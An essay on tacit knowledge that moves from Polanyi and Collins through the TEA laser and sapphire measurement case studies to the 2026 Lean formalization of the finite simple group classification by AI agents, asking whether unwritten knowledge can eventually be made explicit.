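# Weak and strong tacit knowledge, and whether tacitness is permanent

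## What it means that knowledge cannot be put into words

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, or cannot state. Most cyclists cannot say how they keep their balance. Doctors often see what is wrong with a patient before they can give their reasons, and fluent speakers follow rules of grammar that they would struggle to list. Philosophers, sociologists, economists and writers on management all use the term. It also comes up in debates about artificial intelligence, because people who write rules for a machine can include only what they can state. These groups do not agree on what the term means. Some use it for knowledge that merely happens to be unwritten and others for knowledge that nobody could write down, so an argument that is sound for one kind can fail for the other.

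The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. He gave the idea its best-known form in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he proposes to reconsider human knowledge starting from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can recognise a face they know among a thousand others, or even a million, but they usually cannot say how they do it. Polanyi concludes that most of this knowledge cannot be put into words.

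### What the sentence leaves open

In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton (2013) asks whether Polanyi, in claiming that we can know more than we can tell, tacitly meant "at any one particular time" or meant that we can never tell it. If the limit applies only at any one time, someone might eventually describe a whole face bit by bit. This would not work if the bits themselves cannot be put into words.

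The meaning of "tell" is also unclear. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Collins (2010) collects cases that ordinary usage does not settle. In one, someone enciphers the map reference for a meeting of submarines. In another, someone recites the rules for solving differential equations to a listener who cannot use them. In a third, a lover hands over a single red rose without using any words. Whether anyone has been told anything seems to depend on who receives the message and what they can already do.

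Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, had already described a case in which a tool helps someone convey what they cannot put into words. A witness's verbal description of a face will usually fit millions of people, although the witness could tell the right man from all of them at a glance. The British police therefore used a file of slides showing 550 facial characteristics, such as sets of eyes, lips and chins. The witness chose the slides closest to the face they remembered, and the police assembled them into a composite picture.

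The witness presumably learns nothing new about the face by going through the slides, but gains a new way to describe it. Whoever made the file supplied a set of eyes and chins to choose from, and with these a witness can convey a good deal that they could not put into English.

Polanyi was cautious about the result, which could serve only as one clue among others. The witness also has to see which chin in the file is closest to the remembered one, and the file contains no instructions for comparing a chin with a memory. That comparison is itself an act of recognition, much like the one the witness could not explain. An experimenter might collect thousands of such choices and work out which differences sway the witness, but that would be the experimenter's discovery, and the witness could go on choosing without ever hearing of it.

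Whether people can tell what they know also depends on how they are asked. When investigators showed Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, Fuchs hesitated, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Polanyi adds that a witness may fail with a photograph and still pick out the right person at an identification parade. Since 1962, police have moved from mechanical kits for composing faces to software, and from separate features towards the face as a whole. Saying that somebody cannot tell what they know therefore leaves out who is to do the telling, to whom, with what tools, by when and in what form.

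### Attending from clues to a whole

Polanyi also used Gestalt psychology, a school that studied how people perceive wholes and not just collections of parts, to explain why people often cannot put what they know into words. Polanyi (1966) argues in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that someone who recognises a face attends from the features to the face they make up. They have "focal" awareness of the face and "subsidiary" awareness of the features, which they rely on without attending to. The same happens when someone feels their way in the dark with a stick. At first they feel the stick jerk against their palm, but with practice they feel its far end touching things instead.

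Polanyi held that nobody can attend to a clue and rely on it at the same time. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to keep playing, and a word loses its meaning when someone repeats it twenty times while attending to their lips and tongue. If stating a clue requires attending to it, nobody can state a clue while relying on it.

This restricts only when people can put their knowledge into words, so it is a milder claim than the famous sentence suggests. The pianist can stop, watch the fingers and describe what they do. Polanyi accepts this, noting that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill and that this may help with training. Meek (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge*, a review that takes Polanyi's side, also allows that people may be able to articulate at another time what they cannot while they depend on it.

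Some clues are harder to observe than others. If a person looks at a finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and moves it back and forth, the finger seems to swell as it approaches, because the paper hides the surroundings that normally keep its apparent size steady. Anyone could look directly at those surroundings, but nobody can directly experience the clues that come from their own eye muscles and inner ear. Other people may still be able to observe such clues. Polanyi cites an experiment by Hefferline and colleagues in which a person learned to silence an unpleasant noise by a muscular twitch too slight to feel. The person could not have reported the twitch, but the experimenters detected it by amplifying the muscle's electrical currents a million times.

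Polanyi thinks the act of putting the clues together is permanently tacit. Someone who has learned the fragments of a skill must still discover how to coordinate them, which the teacher could not tell them. Written instructions have the same limit, because a reader must still understand and apply them. Polanyi therefore concludes that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable." This conclusion goes well beyond the point about timing, and the example of the pianist's trouble with his fingers does little to support it.

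Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge second stab*, questions whether recognition always has this structure. He discusses another of Polanyi's examples, picking out one's own macintosh from among twenty. Polanyi's account holds generally only if people always recognise a thing by way of other features and lack focal awareness of those features. Thornton doubts both conditions. There may be no informative answer to how someone recognises a patch of colour, and to supply one Polanyi has to suppose that people have subsidiary awareness of traces in their own brains. The coat's owner may be looking hard at the sleeve and the shoulder and simply lack the vocabulary of tailoring, but can still point and say that they recognise the coat by how it looks here.

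The objection counts against Polanyi's account as a theory of all recognition, but it doesn't affect the examples of the pianist and the stick. It also suggests another explanation for the witness's difficulty, since the witness may be fully aware of the remembered chin and lack only general terms for it. Thornton and the philosopher Neil Gascoigne therefore distinguish articulating knowledge, which may involve showing, from codifying it in terms that don't depend on the original situation.

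### Weak and strong, in practice and in principle

Collins observes that dictionaries define "tacit" as unspoken, which describes how things happen to be, whereas Polanyi's sentence is about what people can and cannot do. To articulate knowledge is to convey it to someone by any use of signs, including "like this". Knowledge is weakly tacit if nobody has articulated it yet but nothing fundamental prevents anyone from doing so. It is strongly tacit if people cannot articulate it, either in practice, with the people, tools and budgets there are now, or in principle, with any people, tools and budgets whatever.

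For a witness who had only words, much of a remembered face was strongly tacit in practice. The slide file let the witness convey part of it. A claim that knowledge is tacit in practice therefore applies only to a particular time, since a new instrument or a larger budget can make it false. A claim that knowledge is tacit in principle has no such time limit, so it needs a reason why every attempt to put the knowledge into words must fail. A long run of failures is not enough, because a later attempt could still succeed.

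Thornton points out that an account of tacit knowledge has to show both that it is tacit and that it is knowledge. It is hard to say what a person knows if nobody can express any of the content, but the knowledge begins to look explicit if somebody can. Collins is untroubled by this puzzle in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, where he says that someone who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride one, whether or not they know how they do it.

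Other writers use "weak" and "strong" differently. Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, reports that Georg Hans Neuweg calls tacit knowing weak when the knower cannot put it into propositions but an outside observer can, as a physicist might do for a cyclist, and strong when nobody can under any circumstances. By this definition, the twitch in Hefferline's laboratory was weakly tacit, although the person who made it could not report it.

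Collins grades tacit knowledge as weak (relational), medium (somatic) or strong (collective). Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated because of secrecy, oversight or mismatched assumptions between people. A person cannot state or use somatic tacit knowledge as rules because of how bodies and brains work, though scientists may be able to describe it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it only by taking part in that community's life.

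These grades do not match the two-way distinction exactly. Relational knowledge is weakly tacit in the sense that nothing deep prevents anyone from articulating it, but it need not be weakly tacit in Neuweg's sense, since a person who keeps a secret could state it. Somatic knowledge falls on both sides, because the person who has it may be unable to state it while a scientist can. Collins counts both kinds as explicable in principle. Even the strong grade is less absolute than its name suggests. The physician Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, takes Collins to have shown that no supercomputer or army of researchers could ever make collective knowledge wholly explicit. Collins's reply is more guarded. He says that people cannot explicate it "as far as we can foresee" by incremental steps from what they know now, but that some genius might find a scientific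 explanation of the social tomorrow. This is closer to a claim about what is possible in practice, over a long horizon, than to a claim about what is possible in principle.

People also can't tell from their own experience which grade of tacit knowledge they are dealing with. Collins says that all the kinds feel the same to someone who is trying to learn, and that they mostly occur together. When an expert reports being unable to put a skill into words, the report is good evidence that the expert lacks the words, but it does little to show why.

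### Goals that a procedure can check

The reason people cannot put their knowledge into words matters when they want to hand a task to an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking actions. They can give the agent its goal as a formal objective, written so that a fixed procedure decides whether the agent met it. Examples include logic formulas, reward programs and software test suites.

A delivery robot might be told to "reach A and never enter B", where A and B are regions on a map. It has met the objective if at least one of its successive positions lies in A and none lies in B. A short program can check this from a list of the positions, and two people who run it on the same list will get the same answer. Somebody had to decide where the edges of B lie, which may have taken experience and judgement, but running the check requires neither.

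A program can check that a briefing note fits on two pages, opens with a recommendation and gives a source for every figure, but a note can pass all these tests and still not help the minister decide. An official who has read a few thousand briefing notes will often see this within a minute, yet may be as unable to explain it as the witness with the face. Since there is no obvious condition to write down for "a good briefing note", people usually use a learned objective instead. They train a model on examples, demonstrations or human judgements, and the goal is whatever the model learns from them.

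One argument against using formal objectives to direct AI agents is that people know more about what they want than they can tell. Any objective they write down will therefore leave some of it out, and an agent that pursues the written objective will miss what they left out. The strength of this argument depends on which version of tacitness is true of the knowledge in question. If the official has merely never sat down to list what makes a note good, writing the list would solve the problem, and might take an afternoon or a month. If nobody can produce the list with present tools and budgets, the argument holds for now. It holds permanently only if nobody could ever produce the list, but the case against formal objectives may not need so strong a claim.

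It also matters whether the limits of articulation can change. The slide file of facial features lets a witness convey a face they could not describe, but the witness still cannot explain how they match the slides to their memory. Better tools might help people express more of what they know while some judgement always remains tacit, or they might eventually make that judgement explicit too.

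## Building a laser from written instructions

Physicists have better tools than most people for stating what they know, including equations, circuit diagrams and scale drawings. But in the early 1970s, one laboratory could not build another's laser from written instructions alone. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill of building it spread. When he first described the process, he compared it to learning a new language and had never heard of tacit knowledge. He later recalled that a referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge.

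### Seven laboratories and one laser

A gas laser of this kind needs an electrical discharge that spreads evenly through the gas. Raising the pressure gives more power, but at high pressure the discharge tends to collapse into an arc, like lightning. In early 1970, when nobody else had got above about half an atmosphere, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Its designers used pulses too short for an arc to build up. They also sent the discharge across the laser instead of along its length, which kept the voltage manageable. Physicists soon called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric".

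The apparatus cost between £500 and £2,000, most of which went on mirrors and instruments that a laser laboratory would already own. Anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* reports that he visited six of them and asked the scientists in detail where they had got their information. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, by visiting it, telephoning or exchanging staff. Two people described failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

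Visits did not guarantee success either. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up. Another scientist, who had already built one, had surprising difficulty building a second.

Even so, someone might still have been able to write adequate instructions. The early articles were mainly claims of priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Authors who wanted to help could give better instructions. By the time Collins published his study, one journal article gave scale drawings, part numbers and directions for making a special tool, and an American university laboratory had set out to build a laser from it. Its staff began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Nobody yet knew whether the laboratory would succeed.

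### The short lead

The early documents left out the length of a wire. The laser drew its pulse from a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, which was heavy and about the size of a car battery. A lead joined it to the laser's top electrode. A circuit diagram shows this connection as a line but does not show how long the wire should be. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, explain that someone working from the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work.

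The length of the lead matters because of inductance, the tendency of a conductor to oppose changes in the current flowing through it. A longer lead has more inductance, so the current takes longer to rise, and the TEA laser has to deliver its pulse before an arc can form. A group with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, where a short lead would reach. Visitors who copied the frame also copied the short lead, so they could build a working laser without knowing that the length mattered. Collins and Thorne describe the bench and the frame as two "traditions" that people only later explained in terms of inductance. But they think whoever first turned the capacitor over probably had inductance in mind.

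The original study contains a similar case. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory realised that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought unimportant. He attributed this realisation to his previous experience.

Instructions could also mislead by including a detail that did not matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to machine them very precisely. A British group found this impossible, and Collins estimates that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both sets worked perfectly well.

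Even the people who developed the laser had not settled on how it worked, and one of them had four theories that contradicted each other. To leave nothing out, an author would have had to describe every feature of the apparatus, without being able to say which ones mattered.

### Why things go unsaid

Collins later classed much of what the laser builders lacked as relational tacit knowledge, the weakest of his three grades. He had already distinguished several of its causes in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), a study of a difficult measurement on sapphire crystals.

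The simplest cause is secrecy. No British laboratory refused a visitor outright, and nearly all said that anyone could look around, but the universities saw one another as competitors. Some showed visitors only part of the apparatus. Others answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing. One scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". This approach was effective because visitors could not ask about details they did not realize were important.

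People who want to help can still leave things out because they and their visitors have different ideas of what matters, which Collins calls mismatched salience. An expert who always mounts the capacitor in a frame may never think to warn a visitor against putting it on the bench, and the visitor has no reason to ask. Other details, such as the right amount of grease on a thread, are hard to describe but easy to point at or demonstrate.

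Experts may also do something correctly without recognising that it matters, and visitors pick up the habit from them. This happened with the short lead, at least among the laboratories that copied it. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), a working-paper version of the sapphire study, adds the example of the violin maker Stradivarius, who passed on to his apprentices a varnish whose importance people had only just recognised when the paper was written.

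Collins's list in the sapphire study also includes abilities that people learn by unconscious imitation, such as forming acceptable sentences in their native language. These fall outside the relational grade. Collins thinks they played little part in the sapphire case because the physicists already shared the same broad language of science.

The causes have different remedies. An agreement to share can end secrecy, and a day working side by side will often reveal what one person forgot to mention. Neither is enough when the experts themselves do not know that a detail matters. Somebody then has to find that out by experiment or by working out the physics.

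### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

An object's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists planning new gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, because these would add less noise to the signal. For about twenty years Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match these results, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million.

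To measure Q, the experimenters hang a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber. They set the cylinder ringing with an electric field and use a laser to track the vibrations as they fade. Energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the Q look lower than it is. Mistakes therefore tend to produce low readings, and most of the skill lies in preventing these losses.

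In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tested it for three weeks with twenty different suspensions but never got a reading above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his laboratory's notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said.

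The Glasgow team went on trusting him because they had seen how he worked. He came back in 1999 with another crystal, and in mid-June, after about 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, they measured a Q of over 100 million. An American-grown crystal gave a similar result. A member of the team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Some of what the group learned from Checkhov could have been written in a sentence or two. He pumped out less air for trial runs, which halved a wait of about two and a half hours, and he hung the crystal on a much shorter thread. The Russians had published a diagram showing a very short suspension, but readers could easily take it for a schematic that was not drawn to scale. Checkhov also used fine Chinese silk instead of the steel piano wire the Glasgow group had been using.

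The grease was harder to specify because there was no vocabulary for the exact amount. Braginsky and his colleagues had written in a book that a fatty film between thread and crystal was important, and had suggested pork fat. With too little grease, the thread may stick and slip, and with too much, the crystal wobbles. One Glasgow physicist judged the amount by looking at the band of grease the thread left on the crystal, and said there was "a feel for what's enough". Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method, found that it worked only for people with the right kind of skin, and began to write entries such as "Fred-greased Russian thread" in their notebooks.

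They also learned to be more patient. In the past, if several runs in a morning gave the same figure, they would have been tempted to accept it, but Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he believed such a figure. Collins thinks authors could convey much of this in print by reporting how many attempts their first success took and how many a new sample still takes. Scientists rarely do so, because admitting the difficulty looks like weakness.

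Checkhov brought thread and crystals with him as well as skill, so the case is not a clean test of personal contact. The result with American-grown sapphire does show that the Russian measurements did not depend on special crystals. In July 1999 an Australian group also briefly reported matching those measurements independently, using tungsten wire. Checkhov's visits were probably the quickest way for the Glasgow group to learn, but other physicists could apparently obtain the same results without them.

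### Whether anyone knew about the lead

Thornton doubts that the short lead is an example of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, he accepts that the laser builders had no explicit knowledge of how long the lead could be, but argues that they seem not to have had any other kind of knowledge of it either. Their leads were short because they had copied a design, and they were not responding to the length.

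Collins's remark about the cyclist, made in reply to another critic, Charles Lowney, is his general answer to this sort of objection. He thinks the puzzle arises because philosophers start from a definition of knowledge rooted in the explicit. He says they could forget about the puzzle if they started from the idea that to know something is to know how to do something. By that standard, scientists who can build a working laser know how to build one.

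This seems right, but it does not show that the builders knew anything about the lead itself. Suppose a laboratory had needed the space above the electrode and moved the capacitor to the bench. Its staff would not have expected trouble, and they would not have known where to look when the laser stopped working. They knew how to build the whole arrangement, but they could rely on that knowledge only if they did not change it. If its designer did choose the frame to reduce inductance, then one person knew about the lead, and the others copied the frame without knowing why it was chosen.

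Thornton's objection also shows how the lead differs from a secret. Patient questioning might get a secret out of someone, but a physicist who had merely copied the lead could not have explained its importance. Investigators had to discover that, just as they had to discover the muscle twitch in Hefferline's laboratory.

### What it costs to write things down

Economists have asked why people would bother to write down what they know. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offer what they call a sceptical economist's guide to tacit knowledge. They think that people often call knowledge tacit when it is only uncodified. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, sets out their argument in detail. Cowan, David and Foray put aside knowledge that nobody could articulate as "not very interesting" and concentrate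 on what people could write down but have not. Whether people write it down depends on the costs and benefits as they see them.

Much of the cost of writing knowledge down comes at the start, because people need concepts and agreed terms for a new activity before they can write usefully about it. Cowan and colleagues call the resulting reference a codebook, a kind of authorised dictionary that readers use to decode messages. Once it exists, adding to it is much cheaper, though somebody must keep it consistent, which is hardest while the activity is still changing. Writing knowledge down is most useful when people need to pass it on, remember it, adapt it or combine it with something else. Cowan and Foray (1997) had argued in an earlier paper, *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, that new technology was generally lowering the cost. If they are right, people will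 write down more of what they know.

Much of the laser story fits this account. A university that published full instructions would have helped its rivals and gained little. Two North American laboratories sold patent rights to manufacturers, which gave them a reason to explain their work. They supplied both engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy, so the drawings were presumably not enough. The lead fits less well, because a builder who had merely copied it could not have written down why it mattered, whatever the incentive. Somebody had to find that out first.

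Cowan and colleagues also argue that observers can mistake well-documented knowledge for tacit knowledge. Researchers may know their field's codebook so well that they never open or mention it, except when they have a dispute or someone's memory fails. An observer who never sees the codebook in use may conclude that none exists. Cowan and colleagues think many studies claiming a crucial role for tacit knowledge made this mistake by relying on an "overly casual observational test".

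Trained physicists, who presumably had the standard textbooks, tried to build the TEA laser from documents and failed. This is stronger evidence than if Collins had only noticed that nobody was consulting a manual. A codebook existed in the background, since the relation between a wire's length and its inductance was ordinary physics, but the builders could not learn from any document that this relation would decide whether the laser worked.

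Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, criticize the economists' argument for neglecting the difference between knowledge about the world and skill. They also say that people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing some of its character, and that codification is not always progress.

In Kimble's example of such a loss, early knowledge-management projects at Xerox recorded how the company thought its employees should work and ignored what they had learned in practice. That practical knowledge later proved vital. Writing knowledge down can also do harm when nothing is lost, because competitors can copy a firm's know-how more easily once it is documented. Cowan and colleagues themselves accept that excessive codification can lock an organisation into obsolete ideas.

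Another critic, Paul Duguid, objects that a codebook is useful only to someone who can understand it. If the book has to explain itself, the explanation is circular, and if a second book explains the first, readers will need a third to explain the second. Cowan and colleagues partly concede the point, allowing that some of the codes may rest on tacit knowledge and that what is codified for one person may be tacit for another. Duguid's objection is a serious problem for the idea that people could write down everything they know, but much less of a problem for the claim that they would write down far more if it were cheaper or better rewarded.

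### New knowledge that nobody has stated yet

Collins agrees with the economists that people can make relational tacit knowledge explicit, at least "a bit at a time". For example, anyone can now write in a manual that the lead should be short. But he does not think science will ever run out of such knowledge. In the sapphire study, he argued that as long as science develops, new experiments will keep passing through a stage when nobody fully understands them and experimenters can pass on some of the necessary skills only tacitly.

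Collins and Thorne restated the point in 2026, saying that relational tacit knowledge can be made explicit but that more of it keeps arriving as scientists try new things. People who see one item after another become explicit may think that science is on its way to being completely written down. Collins and Thorne think this could happen only if science stopped inviting in new and imperfect ideas, and so froze.

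Their conclusion can hold even if every item can eventually be put into words. Suppose a field of research produces twenty new unstated details a year, and each goes unstated for three years. At any given time there will be about sixty of them. If better tools cut the delay to one year, the number falls to twenty. It reaches zero only if the delay disappears or the field stops producing anything new. If the tools also sped up invention, the number could even rise.

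Collins and Thorne do not measure how fast new items arrive, and the rate must differ greatly between activities. It should be low where a technique has stopped changing. In 2001 Collins expected that people would eventually make the sapphire measurement with "turnkey" equipment, without learning the skill. A similar change had already begun with the TEA laser in the early 1970s, when two Canadian firms were manufacturing it. One British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build its own, and so no longer needed to know how to make one.

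## Writing out a 15,000-page proof for a computer

Mathematicians, like physicists, leave some of what they know unsaid, even though a proof involves no equipment and each of its statements should follow from earlier ones. The longest proof that people have ever written depended for decades on a small community of specialists who knew how its parts fitted together. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that AI agents, directed by its staff, had written out the whole proof in a form that a computer could check.

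### A complete list of simple groups

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone. For example, there are 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same as before. Doing any two of these rotations in a row gives the same result as one of the 24, and each rotation has an inverse that undoes it. Mathematicians can break any finite group down into simple groups, which can't be broken down further, much as they can factor a whole number into primes.

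The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups. Axiom's announcement, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), compares it to a periodic table. The list contains eighteen infinite families, each with a common pattern, and 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

Besides finding the groups, mathematicians had to prove that every finite simple group was on the list. About 100 of them wrote the proof, in more than 500 articles that run to roughly 15,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who had drawn up a 16-step plan for the later stages, dated the proof's completion to February 1981.

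### The people who knew how it fitted together

Group theorists relied on more than the articles. Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, found that they passed on many of their techniques in person and often informally. The printed proofs were a kind of shorthand for arguments they had already worked through together. By the 1980s only a dwindling community knew how to find the papers and piece them together. Steingart calls the danger "uninvention", a term from research on nuclear weapons for losing the ability to make something when the people who know how to make it die.

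In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, the philosophers Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2021) use Steingart's study to ask who knew the proof. No one had read all of it. The reviewer of one 260-page paper admitted that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details". Gorenstein had been unable to follow a proof by John Walter, and when an interviewer asked him about it, he replied, "Neither could the referee." Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that the community knew the proof only in the sense that its members each knew parts of it, and a few knew how the parts connected.

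Group theorists also knew that many of the papers contained mistakes. They called a mistake "local" if experts could repair it with known methods, and they still counted the theorem as proved, so the proof's standing depended on having experts available to make the repairs. Mathematicians in other areas also often leave published mistakes uncorrected. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, writes that the correction usually "lives in the folklore of the community". Some theorems in the classification were so well known to specialists that nobody had written them down. Stephen Smith, one of those specialists, said in 2015, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." Much of what they knew was relational tacit knowledge, which they could have written down if they had had the time and a reason to.

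Even the specialists did not always know where the gaps were. One step of the proof concerned "quasithin" groups, a class that needed its own treatment. Geoff Mason announced a classification of them in about 1980 but never published it. According to Michael Aschbacher in *Quasithin Groups*, Mason distributed his manuscript slowly, section by section, and the few people who had copies took years to realise that it was incomplete. Aschbacher and Smith eventually classified the quasithin groups themselves. Their work, published in 2004, fills 1,200 pages in two volumes and adds no new groups to the list, as Ronan reports in *The Classification*. The theorem had been right, but Gorenstein had declared the proof complete while this part was still missing.

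In the early 1980s, group theorists had also begun a "second-generation" proof to correct the errors and show how everything connects. Forty years later they had published eight of a planned eleven volumes.

### What a proof checker demands

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps that they generally use software. Lean, the software that Axiom used, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its core, the kernel, applies a fixed set of logical rules and rejects any step that does not follow from them. An author can type "sorry" as a placeholder for an unfinished part of a proof, but a complete proof must not contain any of these placeholders.

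Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper, explains that authors often omit conditions they gave earlier, or expect readers to see that two definitions are equivalent. Experienced readers may correct a wrong symbol without realizing it. Lean does not accept such omissions or errors, so somebody has to write in every condition and step.

A proof that passes this test is codified in the fullest sense. Lean's kernel uses only the text, whereas one group of laser builders also telephoned the authors. Duguid's objection that a codebook needs a reader who understands it has less force here, because the kernel can check a proof by applying rules to symbols without understanding what they mean. However, this shows only that the proof is valid, and someone who knows what the symbols mean still has to confirm which theorem it proves.

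Stating a theorem in Lean takes far less work than proving it. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented a formal statement of the classification seven years earlier. The project used a special axiom called "omitted" to leave out the proofs.

### Twenty-four days

In September 2026, a complete formal proof still seemed far off. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick had built an AI system called FormaTheoria, which had written about 994,000 lines of Lean in seven months. It had proved four theorems on the way to the classification, including the odd-order theorem, which had taken 15 people six years to formalize. But team member Zhou Yuan told Han that the full classification was still a huge distance away. Less than eight weeks later, Axiom announced that it had finished.

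The work took 24 days. *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (机器之心, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes how Axiom organised it. The project began with a map of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which dozens of agents claimed and worked on in parallel. Some agents split theorems into parts, some wrote proofs and others reviewed them. Mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles while engineers coordinated the agents.

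Early on, the agents often proved something other than what the project needed. 机器之心 compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepts such a proof because the conclusion follows from the assumption, even though the strength of the piers remains unproved. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on unproved assumptions. Lean could check whether an agent had proved a given statement, but not whether it was the statement the project needed.

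On 10 October the team celebrated a proof that the Monster is simple. Three days later, the agents completed only one milestone all day, because the remaining tasks contained many smaller, hidden problems. Axiom then split the work into smaller pieces and required agents to explain how the smaller proofs would combine into the result they needed.

The finished proof has 43.1 million lines, or nearly 2,900 for each page of the original. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 715 papers and books in the project's map of the proof. The agents could also build on earlier formal work, including about 1.2 million lines from the Qiuzhen-CFSG project.

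Nine days after the announcement, Axiom released another formalization, described in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. It covers a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry, so the method was not limited to one theorem. No one had been able to write out proofs on this scale before, and within a few months it became practical.

The agents had an advantage they would not have in most other fields. Mathematicians agree on what makes a proof correct, and a program can check every step without supervision. A laser can also be tested, but someone has to build it first. Making agents faster would not by itself create an agreed test for work that lacks one, such as writing a good briefing note.

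### The gaps in the published proof

Most of the errors Axiom found were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. But the team also had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments.

One of the errors was in Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups, which had itself filled a gap. They stated in a lemma that two quantities are equal. An agent found a counterexample, the group SL₂(5), for which one quantity is 1 but the equation requires it to be 2. Replacing the equals sign with an inequality makes the lemma true, but a later argument relied on the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases.

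The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps mathematicians identify a whole group from part of its structure. In a 1986 proof, Walter had assumed that a certain operation on groups in one family always produces groups in the same family. The agents found that applying the operation to a group called PSL₂(49) can produce PSL₂(7), which is outside that family. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true but its proof was flawed.

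Axiom consulted two veterans of the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. A theory Solomon proposed in 1976 provided the key idea for a new route, and the agents completed that route by constructing and proving a new theorem. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route through the first-generation methods that did not need the new theorem. This suggests that Walter's error was local in the group theorists' sense, since known methods were enough to repair it. But Axiom had still turned to members of the generation whose loss Steingart had warned about, and it is unclear whether the agents would have found a repair without them.

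Walter's error also differs from the conditions that authors leave out because every specialist knows them. The assumption was false, so nobody could have justified it by being more forthcoming. As with the laser's short lead, somebody had to investigate before anyone could write down what mattered.

The agents seem to have filled in many of the ordinary omissions without asking anyone. They worked from the published papers and proved the missing steps again. So it is sometimes possible to make knowledge explicit without getting it from the people who have it, if someone else can work it out afresh. This is an important exception to the idea that unwritten knowledge disappears with its holders, but it requires enough of a written record to start from.

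### Checking what the computer has proved

A formal proof is useful only if its final statement means what mathematicians think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, gives a small example in a 2026 post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as properly written even though it is false.

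Such a slip is easy to spot in two lines of code, but the definitions behind Axiom's statement of the classification take up about 5,600 lines and include all the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully, and he thought the existence of the proof was by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

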